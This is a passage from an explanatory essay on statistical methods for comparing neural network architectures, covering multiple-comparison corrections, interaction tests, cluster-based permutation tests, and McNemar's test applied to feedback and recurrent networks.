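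| Runs per network | Smallest possible p-value | Fewest cells out of 50 that Benjamini-Hochberg can declare | Can Bonferroni declare any? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | cannot declare any | no |
| 4 | 0.029 | 29 | no |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 8 | no |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 3 | no |
| 7 | 0.0006 | 1 | yes |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 1 | yes |

With five runs, about 16% of the tests in a large grid must reach the smallest possible p-value (0.0079/0.05 ≈ 0.16), whether the grid has 50 tests or 300. Including cells where nobody expects a difference, such as those at the first time step, makes this share harder to reach. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a smaller family of tests beforehand. If they test only the last time step at the five noise levels, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/5 = 0.01, so a single cell with complete separation is significant under either correction.

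Ten unpaired instances per network are enough to avoid these problems, because the smallest possible p-value can pass even a Bonferroni correction for more than 4,000 tests. With ten paired runs, however, the smallest p-value a sign-flip test can give is 0.002, so no cell in a family of 50 could pass a Bonferroni correction.

The t-test does not have this limit, but it still loses power. With ten runs per network and a true gap of one standard deviation, the chance of detecting the gap falls from 56% at a threshold of 0.05 to about 9% at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.001. Any cell that passes the Bonferroni threshold will have an observed gap of at least 1.75 standard deviations.

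The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold depends on the data, so unlike a fixed threshold, it can change with the number of runs. If the invented grid had come from only five networks of each kind, with the same means and standard deviations, every t would be smaller by a factor of √2 and would have 8 degrees of freedom instead of 18. The smallest p-value would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.008.

| Correction | Ten runs per network | Five runs per network |
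|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 9 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 16 | 0 |
| Bonferroni | 6 | 0 |

When the number of runs is halved, the uncorrected tests lose a little more than half of their findings and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure loses all of them. Each cell has a larger p-value, and because fewer cells have small p-values, the procedure also applies a stricter limit to the rest. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore be cautious about adding noise levels. Extra levels take almost no computation, because the same trained networks can be tested again, but only extra runs, which take far more, add independent evidence about the architecture.

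### Testing whether feedback helps only with dropout

None of the tests so far addresses the central claim of Greco and colleagues, that feedback helps only with dropout. Testing this claim requires comparing the benefit of feedback with dropout to its benefit without dropout. It is not enough to find a significant difference between feedback and feedforward networks with dropout and a non-significant difference without it, because this can happen even when the two benefits hardly differ.

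In this hypothetical cell of the grid, each accuracy is the mean over ten networks, and the standard deviation across networks is 2 percentage points in all four conditions.

| Training | Feedforward (%) | Feedback (%) | Gain from feedback | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 60.0 | 62.2 | 2.2 | 0.024 |
| Without dropout | 50.0 | 51.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 |

The claim requires a test of the difference between the two gains, known as the interaction between feedback and dropout. Finding one gain significant and the other not significant doesn't show that they differ. The interaction is 2.2 − 1.2 = 1.0 point. Each mean has a standard error of 2/√10 = 0.632, and the interaction involves four independent means, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.632²) = 1.26. That gives t = 0.79 with 36 degrees of freedom and p = 0.43. The data provide no good evidence that dropout changes the benefit of feedback.

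Suppose the feedback networks trained without dropout had reached 48.8% instead of 51.2%. The gain without dropout would be −1.2 points, still with a p-value of 0.20. The gain with dropout would still be significant and the gain without it would still not be, but the interaction would be 2.2 + 1.2 = 3.4 points, with t = 2.69 and p = 0.011. The same pair of significance results can therefore occur when the evidence for the claim is strong or when it is negligible.

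The second pattern resembles what Greco and colleagues found under Gaussian noise, where feedback networks did worse than feedforward networks when dropout was absent and better when it was present. An interaction test may well support them there, perhaps more strongly than either separate comparison would. Under strong adversarial changes, feedback helped both with and without dropout, so the claim has to be that it helped more with dropout, which only an interaction test can support.

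Comparing the number of significant cells in two grids repeats the same mistake on a larger scale. If Benjamini-Hochberg finds 16 significant cells with dropout and three without, the difference in counts does not test whether dropout changes the effect. Some cells may have passed narrowly in one grid and failed narrowly in the other, and the procedure sets a stricter threshold for a grid with fewer small p-values. The 50 interactions have to be tested directly, as their own family.

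Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting a simple difference of the same size. Four means contribute to the uncertainty instead of two, so each condition needs twice as many runs, and there are twice as many conditions. An 80% chance of detecting an interaction of one standard deviation requires about 32 networks in each of the four conditions, or 128 in total, compared with 34 for a simple difference between two architectures. With ten per condition, as Greco and colleagues had, the interaction must be about 1.8 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

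Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale used to compare accuracies. Suppose feedback raises accuracy from 12% to 15% without dropout and from 40% to 50% with it. The gains of 3 and 10 points are an interaction in percentage points but not in ratios, because feedback multiplies accuracy by 1.25 in both cases. The problem is worst near chance level. Maier reports that on CIFAR-100, with noise on 95% of the pixels, both kinds of network trained without dropout stayed close to chance. An interaction in that cell might mean only that dropout made the networks good enough for a difference to appear. A reversal, in which feedback hurts without dropout and helps with it, avoids this problem because no change of scale can alter which network is more accurate. Establishing a reversal requires evidence that both gains differ from zero in opposite directions, which a significant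 interaction alone does not provide.

A significant interaction shows that feedback helps more with dropout, but it doesn't establish that feedback helps only with dropout. In the first version of the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for the gain without dropout runs from −0.7 to 3.1 points, so the true gain could be larger than the one measured with dropout. Claiming that feedback is useless without dropout would require an equivalence test of the kind that Knopov and Shvai describe.

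Even then, the claim would apply only to this kind of feedback. *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (2021) reports that removing top-down feedback lowered accuracy at higher noise levels in networks whose feedback connections had learned to reconstruct the input. Greco and colleagues trained their networks only to classify, and let them learn how to merge the two streams. They suggest that earlier studies found little benefit from feedback because those studies did not use dropout. That is also a claim about an interaction, and comparing studies with different architectures and training methods is a poor way to test it.

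The control with noisy activity needs the same test, with the noise-trained networks in place of those trained without dropout. Feedback gave an advantage with dropout but none with Gaussian noise on the units, and Maier takes this to show that the effect is specific to dropout. Establishing that would require comparing the gain from feedback under dropout directly with the gain under noise.

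## One test for a whole accuracy curve

When the same twenty networks produce all 50 comparisons in a grid, the comparisons are not independent. If the ten feedback networks happened to start from better initial weights than the ten feedforward ones, they may be more accurate at every time step and noise level for that reason alone.

Extra cells add little when their accuracies are strongly correlated. Suppose accuracies have the same variance in every cell, and those in any two cells have a correlation of 0.8 across networks of the same kind. The average over 50 cells then has 0.8 + 0.2/50 = 0.804 times the variance of a single cell, so the 50 cells are worth about 1.24 independent ones. Adding more noise levels could never bring the variance below 0.8 times that of a single cell, but training twice as many networks would halve the variance of the average.

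### Fifty copies of one test

In the extreme case, the two architectures do not differ and the correlation is perfect, so all 50 p-values are equal. In 95% of studies, the shared p-value is above 0.05 and no cell is significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In the other 5%, it is at or below 0.05, the threshold for the fiftieth rank, so all 50 cells are significant. Every significant result is then a false positive, but this happens in only 5% of studies, so the false discovery rate is still 5%.

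With 50 independent tests and no true difference, the false discovery rate is also 5%, but a study with any false positives usually has only one. The average number of false positives per study is about 0.06 if the tests are independent and 2.5 if they are perfectly correlated.

The contrast between independent and correlated cells remains when some differences are real. In the earlier example, 15 cells had large true differences and 35 had none. If the cells are independent, 43% of studies contain at least one false positive, usually one among 16 findings. If the 35 cells are copies of each other, only 5% of studies contain false positives, but in those studies 35 of the 50 significant cells are false. The false discovery rate is 3.5% in both cases. Because correlated false positives occur together, the 15 neighbouring cells at high noise in the invented grid are weaker support for feedback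 than 15 independent findings would be.

### What the procedure guarantees for correlated tests

Benjamini and Hochberg (*Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, 1995) proved their guarantee for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (*The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency*, 2001) extended it to a kind of positive dependence, which roughly means that a higher test statistic in a cell with no true difference never makes high statistics in the other cells less likely. Their theorem also covers tests with only a few possible p-values, as the lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* point out, so it can apply to exact tests on a few runs.

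For tests that depend on each other in arbitrary ways, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved a weaker bound on the false discovery rate, which multiplies the usual one by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m for m tests. For 50 tests this factor is about 4.5, so a nominal level of 5% guarantees only a rate of at most 22.5%. Dividing the nominal level by 4.5 restores the 5% guarantee and lowers the p-value limits from 0.001–0.050 to about 0.0002–0.011. In the invented grid, this leaves seven significant cells instead of 16, one more than Bonferroni leaves.

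One-sided tests on normally distributed statistics meet the positive-dependence condition if none of the correlations is negative. Most comparisons of networks use two-sided tests, however, and for these the condition can fail even when every correlation is positive, because a two-sided p-value is small for both very high and very low statistics. For about twenty years, many statisticians believed that the procedure controlled the false discovery rate for two-sided tests anyway. *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (2025) still described this claim as unproved, with encouraging empirical results.

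Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, refuted the belief with a proof found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro. In the counterexample, a hidden common factor shifts the test statistics in one direction where there is no true difference and in the opposite direction where there is one. For some values of the factor, true differences become easier to detect and false positives become more common at the same time. The extra detections then loosen the significance threshold for the other tests. With enough tests, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% at a nominal level of 1%.

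The excess can be larger. Lei (2026) showed in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that the worst-case FDR for two-sided tests at a nominal 5% is at least 6.3%. Wei (2026) gave an upper bound in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*. When no cell has a true difference, the chance of any significant result is at most e (2.718) times the nominal level, or 13.6% at 5%, for any number of two-sided tests and any correlations. When some cells do have true differences, Wei's bound can reach 41%, so for 50 tests the older bound of 22.5% is still lower.

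These three results assume normally distributed statistics with known variances, which t-tests on ten networks only approximate. Still, dividing the significance level by 4.5 seems a large correction for an excess of little more than one percentage point in examples built to cause it. In a less extreme example that Wei calculated, with 200 mildly correlated tests, the rate was 0.994 times the nominal 5%. The stricter limits also would not turn correlated cells into separate evidence.

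### The cluster-based permutation test

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier and on a larger scale. Maris and Oostenveld (2007), in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data*, analysed magnetic recordings of one person's brain, made while that person listened to sentences with sensible or absurd endings. The 151 sensors and 600 time points gave 90,600 t-values, none of which was significant after a Bonferroni correction. They then replaced the 90,600 tests with a single test, based on a cluster statistic that Bullmore and colleagues had introduced for brain scans in 1999, and found a clear difference.

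Applied to accuracy curves from two groups of networks, the test works like this:

1. At every time step, calculate the t-statistic for the difference between the groups.
2. Keep the steps where t, ignoring its sign, exceeds a threshold, such as the value for p = 0.05.
3. Join neighbouring steps into clusters if their differences have the same sign.
4. Add up the t-values in each cluster and record the largest sum, again ignoring the sign.
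5. Pool all the networks and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, keeping each network's whole curve together. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on these groups.
6. Do this for every possible relabelling, or for several thousand random ones. The p-value is the share of relabellings, including the real one, whose largest sum is at least as large as the real one.

If the two architectures produce the same distribution of curves, the real labels are one arbitrary way of dividing the networks. Moving whole curves preserves the correlation between time steps, so a network whose accuracy is high by chance at every step stays that way in the relabelled data. The threshold in step 2 doesn't affect the false positive rate, but a high threshold can make the test miss a weak difference that lasts many steps.

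The scope of the result depends on which units the researcher relabels. In their main example, Maris and Oostenveld relabelled single trials from one person, which supports a claim about that person. For claims about a population, they relabel each person's data as a unit. In a comparison of architectures, each trained network takes the place of a person.

### Five networks per group, and ten

The invented grid's curve at 95% noise can serve as an example. The second column below lists the t-statistics that correspond to its ten p-values. The third lists the t-statistics that five networks per group would give with the same means and standard deviations.

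| Time step | t, ten per group | t, five per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 1.15 |
| 4 | **2.17** | 1.53 |
| 5 | **2.83** | 2.00 |
| 6 | **3.22** | 2.28 |
| 7 | **3.77** | **2.67** |
| 8 | **4.23** | **2.99** |
| 9 | **4.65** | **3.29** |
| 10 | **4.97** | **3.51** |

Bold marks the steps where the statistic exceeds the threshold, which is 2.10 for ten networks per group and 2.31 for five. With ten networks per group, the cluster covers steps 4 to 10 and its sum is 25.8. With five, it covers steps 7 to 10 and its sum is 12.5.

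Ten networks can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, which is few enough to try them all. If six of the 252 relabellings have a largest sum of 12.5 or more, p is 6/252 = 0.024. The smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079, the same as for a rank test.

Twenty networks can be relabelled in 184,756 ways, so researchers usually draw a random sample of relabellings. If 12 of 9,999 sampled relabellings reach 25.8, p is (12 + 1)/(9,999 + 1) = 0.0013. The added 1 counts the real labelling. Maris and Oostenveld left it out, so they reported a p-value of zero when none of 1,000 random relabellings matched their largest cluster.

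For paired networks, the researcher randomly swaps the two curves within each pair. Five pairs allow 32 relabellings and ten allow 1,024, so the p-value cannot get as low as 0.05 with five pairs, just as with a single score per network.

The p-value of 0.0079 for five unpaired networks per group needs no further correction, however many time steps the curve has. In a grid of 50 exact tests, no cell could pass Bonferroni with five networks per group. The single test can also cover the whole grid if cells at adjacent noise levels count as neighbours. If all the differences in the invented grid favour feedback, the 21 cells with uncorrected p-values below 0.05 form one cluster of 19 cells and two isolated cells. One of the isolated cells is the suspicious result at step 4 and 5% noise, which passed Benjamini-Hochberg. In the cluster test, its t-value of 2.68 is compared with the largest cluster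 in each relabelling, and it would probably not be significant.

The related maximum-statistic test allows claims about individual cells. It records the largest absolute t-value in each relabelling, and a cell in the real data is significant if its absolute t-value exceeds 95% of these maxima. If the cells are strongly correlated, this threshold is much less strict than Bonferroni's. But the test gains no power when many neighbouring cells show moderate differences. In the brain recordings, Maris and Oostenveld found that cluster statistics needed only about 30% as many trials to detect the difference as statistics that ignored clusters.

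### Where does the difference begin?

In the invented curve, the cluster starts at step 4 with ten networks per group and at step 7 with five, although the gap between the averages is the same. *How can I determine the onset of an effect?*, a page in the documentation for FieldTrip, the software that implements the test, explains why. A t-statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, so a difference that builds up gradually crosses the threshold earlier with more data. The start of a cluster therefore depends partly on how many networks the researcher trained.

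Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance*, object that many researchers treat the edges of a significant cluster as the beginning and end of an effect. The p-value applies only to the hypothesis that there is no difference at any step. If there is a true difference at some steps, the test does not limit false positives at the others, because chance fluctuations next to the true difference can join its cluster.

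Maris and Oostenveld acknowledged this limit. They argued that separate hypotheses for each sensor and time point make little sense for brain recordings, because every source affects all the sensors and most effects last for many time points. That argument does not apply to the feedback networks. Their wiring rules out any feedback signal at the first step, so separate hypotheses for individual steps are reasonable.

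In the mailing-list answer *Cluster based permutation test interpretation*, Maris (2018) separates inference from interpretation. The p-value supports rejecting the hypothesis of no difference. The cluster's position can then be used, together with earlier findings, to argue for what caused the rejection. FieldTrip's *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test* accordingly advises against writing that there was a significant cluster between two time points. It recommends reporting a significant difference in the range chosen beforehand, then describing where the difference was most pronounced.

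A more practical reply is that other methods locate onsets no better. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, simulated brain signals with a true onset at 160 milliseconds and estimated the onset as the first significant time point. The table gives results from 10,000 simulated experiments with 50 trials per condition.

| Method | Median delay (ms) | Estimates before the true onset |
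|---|---|---|
| Cluster sum | 34 | 0.3% |
| Maximum statistic | 44 | 1.5% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 22 | 32.3% |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 40 | 5.4% |
| Change-point detection | 24 | 5.6% |

The cluster test's estimates of when an effect began tended to be late, but they were rarely early and varied least. Benjamini-Hochberg had the smallest typical delay only because many of its estimates were far too early. Change-point detection, which looks for a shift in the mean and variance of the t-values, had the smallest average error, but it assumes that an effect exists.

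The 0.3% may be optimistic. Rousselet notes that in the simulation by Sassenhagen and Draschkow, the cluster test put the onset too early in more than 20% of runs. That simulation used many electrodes and noise from a real recording, while Rousselet's used one electrode and artificial noise. Neither simulation resembles a curve with ten time steps from a handful of networks, so the methods could rank differently for such a curve.

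Rousselet also raises a more basic objection, which applies even to the maximum-statistic test. An onset consists of no difference followed by a lasting difference. A non-significant result at step 3 and a significant result at step 4 do not establish that there was no difference at step 3, or that the difference changed between the two steps. Inferring an onset from these results is the same mistake as inferring an interaction from one significant gain and one non-significant gain.

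### One number per network

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by reducing each network's curve to one number before comparing the groups. The number might be the average accuracy over all time steps, the area under the curve or the slope of accuracy against noise. With ten networks per group, researchers then have twenty numbers to compare in a single t-test, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Maris and Oostenveld themselves say that a single t-value is enough when the researcher knows in advance where and when to expect an effect.

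The number chosen to summarize the curve strongly affects the chance of detecting a difference. Suppose feedback adds two points of accuracy, but only in the last five of ten steps. Suppose also that accuracies have a standard deviation of two points across networks and a correlation of 0.8 between any two steps. With ten networks per group, the chances of detecting the gain are as follows.

| Number compared | True gain | Standard deviation | Power |
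|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the last step | 2.0 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Average of the last five steps | 2.0 | 1.83 | 64% |
| Average of all ten steps | 1.0 | 1.81 | 22% |

Averaging over only the five steps with a gain helps slightly, because correlated steps share most of their random variation. Including five steps without a gain halves the difference and hardly reduces the spread. If feedback lowered accuracy early and raised it later by the same amount, the difference in overall averages would be zero, but a cluster test could detect that the curves differ.

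The area under a curve can also weight the conditions unequally. With noise on 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95% of the pixels, the usual trapezoid rule gives the middle level 28% of the weight and the lowest and highest levels 11% each, while a plain average gives every level 20%. Researchers have to choose the summary number and its weights before seeing the curves.

### Matching the claim to the test

| Claim | Suitable test | What remains open |
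|---|---|---|
| The curves differ somewhere | Cluster-based permutation test | Where, and whether they differ in average or in spread |
| The networks differ in this cell | Maximum-statistic test | Whether other cells differ too |
| One network is better on average over the chosen steps | One number per network | Whether it leads at every step |
| One network is better at every step from t onward | Tests in reverse order, starting from the last step | Whether the lead began earlier |

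For a new architecture tested with five or ten networks, the best main test is usually a comparison of one number chosen in advance. It gives a gain in percentage points and a confidence interval, while a cluster sum has no useful meaning outside the test. The cluster test is better when researchers can't predict where a difference will appear.

The reverse-order test in the last row tests the final time step at the 5% level, then the step before it, and so on until a result is not significant. No correction for multiple testing is necessary, because a false positive can occur only if the result is significant at the first step in this order that has no true difference. The chance of that is at most 5%, however correlated the steps are.

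With ten networks per group at 95% noise in the invented grid, the p-values stay below 0.05 from step 10 back to step 4, so the researcher can claim a lead from step 4 onward. With Holm's correction for ten tests, the researcher could claim a lead only from step 6. With five networks per group, the reverse-order test stops at step 7. The reverse-order test's weakness is that a non-significant result at step 10 ends the procedure, however clear the difference at step 9. Researchers also have to choose the noise level beforehand. Testing all five levels would require a threshold of 1% for each, and the claim at 95% noise would then begin at step 6.

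A lead detected from step 4 onward may not have begun at step 4. To estimate when it began, FieldTrip suggests fitting a line to the rising part of the difference and finding where the line crosses zero. Resampling whole networks and refitting the line each time would give an interval for that point, but with five networks per group the interval would probably be too narrow. To claim no useful difference before step 4, researchers would need equivalence tests at the first three steps.

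## One trained network per architecture

A permutation test that shuffles trained networks needs several networks of each architecture. Researchers who have trained each architecture only once can still measure variation across test images. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017) did this in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* to test whether recurrent connections, which feed a network's activity back into itself, help networks recognise partly hidden objects. This method can show which of two trained networks is more accurate, but whether it also shows which architecture is better depends on how much chance in training affects accuracy.

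### Six networks

The simplest network, B, has two convolutional layers and only bottom-up connections, which carry signals from the image towards the output. BT adds top-down connections from the second layer to the first, BL adds lateral connections within each layer, and BLT has both. These three recurrent networks process each image for four time steps. Because the extra connections add weights, Spoerer and colleagues also tested two larger feedforward networks. B-F has twice as many filters as B, and B-K has 5 × 5 filters instead of 3 × 3.

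Each network was trained once per image set and tested on 10,000 new images. In the debris sets, 10, 30 or 50 fragments of other digits partly covered a computer-generated digit. In the clutter sets, three to five digits overlapped and the network had to identify all of them. The noise sets used handwritten digits from MNIST with Gaussian noise at two strengths. The table gives the percentage errors for the debris and noise sets.

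| Network | Light debris | Moderate debris | Heavy debris | MNIST, no noise | MNIST, weaker noise | MNIST, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6.24 | 40.73 | 75.63 | 2.99 | 13.01 | 39.04 |
| B-F | 4.23 | 31.16 | 68.49 | 2.42 | 10.59 | 35.15 |
| B-K | 1.73 | 11.68 | 29.58 | 1.43 | 4.04 | 17.44 |
| BT | 1.30 | 7.31 | 17.01 | 0.95 | 1.82 | 8.69 |
| BL | 0.77 | 3.72 | 11.13 | 0.95 | 2.01 | 11.51 |
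| BLT | 0.80 | 3.70 | 9.32 | 0.95 | 1.96 | 8.85 |

Within each image set, Spoerer and colleagues tested all 15 pairs of networks and controlled the false discovery rate at 5% with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Under light and moderate debris, every pair differed except BL and BLT (p = 0.835 and 0.960). Under heavy debris, BLT also beat BL, so the researchers concluded that top-down connections become useful when debris hides more of the digit.

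They had expected no particular benefit from recurrence against plain noise, but the recurrent networks beat the feedforward ones at every noise level. Without noise, the three recurrent networks each misclassified exactly 95 images, so no test of accuracy could separate them. Under the stronger noise, BL did significantly worse than BT and BLT. Results were less uniform with clutter, where B-K and BT did not differ significantly with three digits (p = 0.05) and B-K was better with four and five.

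### McNemar's test

Spoerer and colleagues compared accuracies with McNemar's test, a paired comparison in which test images take the place of seeds. For BL and BT under the stronger noise, the published error rates and test statistic are enough to work out how the 10,000 images divide:

| | BT right | BT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **BL right** | 8,350 | 499 |
| **BL wrong** | 781 | 370 |

The test uses only the 1,280 images that exactly one network classified correctly. If the two trained networks were equally accurate on images of this kind, each would have an even chance of being the correct one on any of these 1,280. BL would then misclassify about 640 of them, with a standard deviation of √1,280/2, or about 18. It misclassified 781, almost eight standard deviations more than expected.

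With b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 281² / 1,280 = 61.7

The 1 corrects for the fact that counts are whole numbers. The difference is significant at the 5% level if χ² is above 3.84.

In the clutter sets, each image produced three to five answers. Answers about the same image are not independent, so Spoerer and colleagues used a variant of the test that allows for this. Randomness in a network's training also affects all of its answers, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from a single run.

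### Testing the slope of error against difficulty

Spoerer and colleagues compared robustness by fitting a line to each network's error rates at difficulty levels 1, 2 and 3. Because the levels are equally spaced, the slope is half the difference between the error rates at levels 1 and 3, and the error rate at level 2 has no effect on it. Under debris, the slopes work out at 34.7 percentage points per level for B, 13.9 for B-K, 7.9 for BT, 5.2 for BL and 4.3 for BLT.

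The difference between two slopes was tested with a permutation test. For each image, the program randomly swaps or keeps the two networks' predictions. It then recalculates the error rates and the two slopes, and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The cluster-based test applied to networks instead relabels each network as a whole.

The recurrent networks were significantly more robust than the feedforward ones to both debris and noise. Under clutter, five of the slopes were between 4.8 and 5.1. Only BT, with a slope of 5.9, was significantly less robust.

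A difference between slopes is an interaction, so it depends on the scale used to measure error. From light to heavy debris, BL's error rose by far fewer points than B's, but it grew by a factor of 14, compared with 12 for B. Chance variation in training also affects the slopes more than it affects a single comparison, because each debris level had its own trained networks and each slope therefore depends on two separate trainings. The shuffling accounts only for variation between images.

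### The case for training only once

Spoerer and colleagues trained each architecture only once because they considered retraining expensive and "redundant, as networks converge on highly similar performance levels". They used the money saved to try more architectures.

Later evidence strengthens the second reason. Two runs of the same training recipe can differ in test accuracy even when neither network is better overall, because each happens to fail on different borderline images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier many thousands of times and split the test images into two halves. After full training, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 percentage points on the other half. Knowing that a network had failed on one image barely helped predict its other errors.

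If a run's errors on different images were independent, McNemar's test would already account for the randomness of training. Suppose a run misclassifies image i with probability εᵢ, independently of its other errors. Two runs of the same recipe then disagree on that image with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). The sum of these probabilities over all images is both the expected number of disagreements and the variance of the difference between the two runs' error counts. McNemar's test estimates that variance by the observed number of disagreements, b + c. Two runs of one architecture would therefore differ significantly only about 5% of the time, and one run of each architecture would be enough for a valid test.

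Real training varies in how close it comes to this ideal. Going by Jordan's figures, the false positive rate is just under 6% for fully trained networks, but about 44% for networks that had seen the training data only four times. Jordan also found real differences in quality between runs when training was unstable or when the test images came from a different source than the training images. In their one experiment of that last kind, Spoerer and colleagues took the networks trained on heavy debris and tested them on uncovered digits, where B-K had an error of 0.34%, BLT 0.55% and BT 3.10%. All pairs differed significantly, but a single run is least trustworthy in comparisons of this kind.

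The argument failed for a recurrent network that labels words in sentences. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) trained the network 100,000 times on each of seven tasks and compared pairs of runs by resampling the test data. Depending on the task, between 11% and 34% of the pairs differed significantly, although both runs came from identical code. When they first selected the best of 50 runs on separate development data for each side of the comparison, 9% to 29% of the pairs still differed significantly. When they compared groups of 25 runs with Welch's t-test, the rate of significant differences fell to about 5%.

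Spoerer and colleagues cite Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998) for their choice of test. Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for algorithms that researchers can run only once, but only if they believe that the choice of training data and the algorithm's internal randomness make little difference. The test gave few false positives in Dietterich's simulations, but the simulations left out internal randomness.

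### This trained network or this architecture?

Dietterich illustrates the two claims with two products. A company that builds one trained classifier into a blood-cell analyser needs to know which classifier is more accurate. A company whose mail filter keeps learning from each user's junk mail needs to know which learning algorithm produces better classifiers. A new architecture is more like the mail filter, because other researchers will train their own networks with it.

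In this invented example, a researcher trains one network of each architecture, A and B, and tests both on the same 10,000 images. Network B is half a percentage point more accurate. The two networks disagree on 500 images, with A alone wrong on 275 and B alone wrong on 225. McNemar's test gives χ² = 49²/500 = 4.8 and p = 0.028. The researcher then trains four more pairs, and the networks in each pair also disagree on 500 images.

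| Pair | A (%) | B (%) | Lead of B | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 92.5 | 0.5 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 92.6 | 91.9 | −0.7 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 0.4 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 92.2 | 91.8 | −0.4 | 0.081 |
| Mean | 92.2 | 92.2 | 0.0 | |

Someone who trained only the first pair would report a significant gain for B, and someone who trained only the second would report a larger one for A. Both p-values are valid evidence that one trained network is better than the other on images of this kind, and a researcher could reasonably pick the better network for a product. However, the five pairs together give no reason to prefer either architecture.

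More test images would not have helped. With 100,000 images and the same proportions, the p-value for the first pair would fall to about 2 in a trillion, but the second pair would still show the opposite difference. Knopov and Shvai express this as a formula. If every run has its own sample of test items, the difference between the means of n runs per method has variance 2(σ² + v)/n, where σ² is the variance in true performance between runs and v is the noise from the limited number of items. A larger test set reduces v but leaves σ² unchanged.

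The sampling error from a finite test set can be smaller or larger than the variation between training runs. In Knopov and Shvai's data on a small image classifier, the noise expected from 10,000 test images was 14% of the variance between runs. For a language model judging the sentiment of 872 sentences, it was 3.6 times the variance between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining a language model changed its score by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark, so papers with one run per recipe account only for the smaller source of error.

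These considerations affect some of Spoerer and colleagues' findings more than others. With one run of each architecture, a gap must exceed 1.96 × √2 = 2.8 times the standard deviation across runs to be significant at the 5% level. Under heavy debris, BT beat B-K by 12.6 points, which chance differences in training could explain only if that standard deviation were above 4.5 points. BLT's lead over BL was 1.8 points, and a standard deviation of 0.65 points would be enough to cast doubt on it.

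The separate trainings for each image set also provide some replication. BLT had a lower error than B-K, the best feedforward network, in all six debris and clutter sets. A sign test that treats each image set as one observation gives p = 0.03. BLT beat BL in five of the six sets, once by only two images, and the same test gives p = 0.22. The evidence for recurrence in general is therefore much stronger than the evidence for adding top-down connections to lateral ones, though McNemar's test was significant for both comparisons under heavy debris.

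### Ten networks with similar accuracy and different insides

Two of the three authors later helped measure how much networks differ when only the seed changes. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten instances each of two feedforward architectures on CIFAR-10. The instances of each architecture differed only in their initial weights and saw the data in the same order. Accuracies ranged from 84.4% to 85.9% for one architecture and from 77.6% to 78.95% for the other. If accuracies are normally distributed, these ranges suggest a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. This small spread supports the claim that networks converge on similar performance, at least for these architectures.

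Mehrer and colleagues also compared how the instances represented images internally. They showed each network 1,000 test images and recorded the activity of every layer. For each layer, they calculated how different the activity was for every pair of images, which gives 499,500 distances. Two networks have similar representations if they place the same images close together and the same images far apart. The measure of similarity was the squared correlation between the two networks' distances, which is the proportion of shared variance.

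The first layers agreed closely, but agreement fell with depth. In the last layer of the more accurate architecture, two instances shared an average of 44% of the variance in distances. The lowest figure for the second architecture was 71%. Changing the initial weights had about as much effect as training on a completely different set of images from the same categories.

Most of the disagreement was about images within a category. The average positions of the ten categories were much more consistent, with 88% of the variance shared. This is probably because training rewards a network for separating cats from ships, which keeps its accuracy within narrow limits, but barely constrains which cats lie close together. One trained network can therefore give a fair estimate of its architecture's accuracy even if its representations are not typical. If a study compares only one network with brain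 recordings, the quality of the match may depend partly on chance. Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating network instances like participants in an experiment and basing conclusions on groups of them.

Ten networks form 45 pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each network belongs to nine of them. A bootstrap interval for the average pairwise agreement therefore has to resample the ten networks, since resampling the 45 pairs would make the interval too narrow.

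Some measures of a network's internals vary less between seeds. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared networks with human brain scans, using five seeds per training method. In a higher visual area, the standard deviation of the match across seeds was at most 0.002, while an interval for one difference that accounted for the choice of images ran from −0.014 to 0.004. More images would therefore have been more useful than more seeds in that comparison.

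### Comparisons of recurrent networks since then

Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021), in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, repeated the comparison with harder images, in which handwritten digits, clothes or household objects partly hide one another. They trained every network five times and drew error bars from the five runs, but they still tested significance with McNemar's test, controlling the false discovery rate across 21 pairs of networks. For the digits and clothes, the test used 100,000 images.

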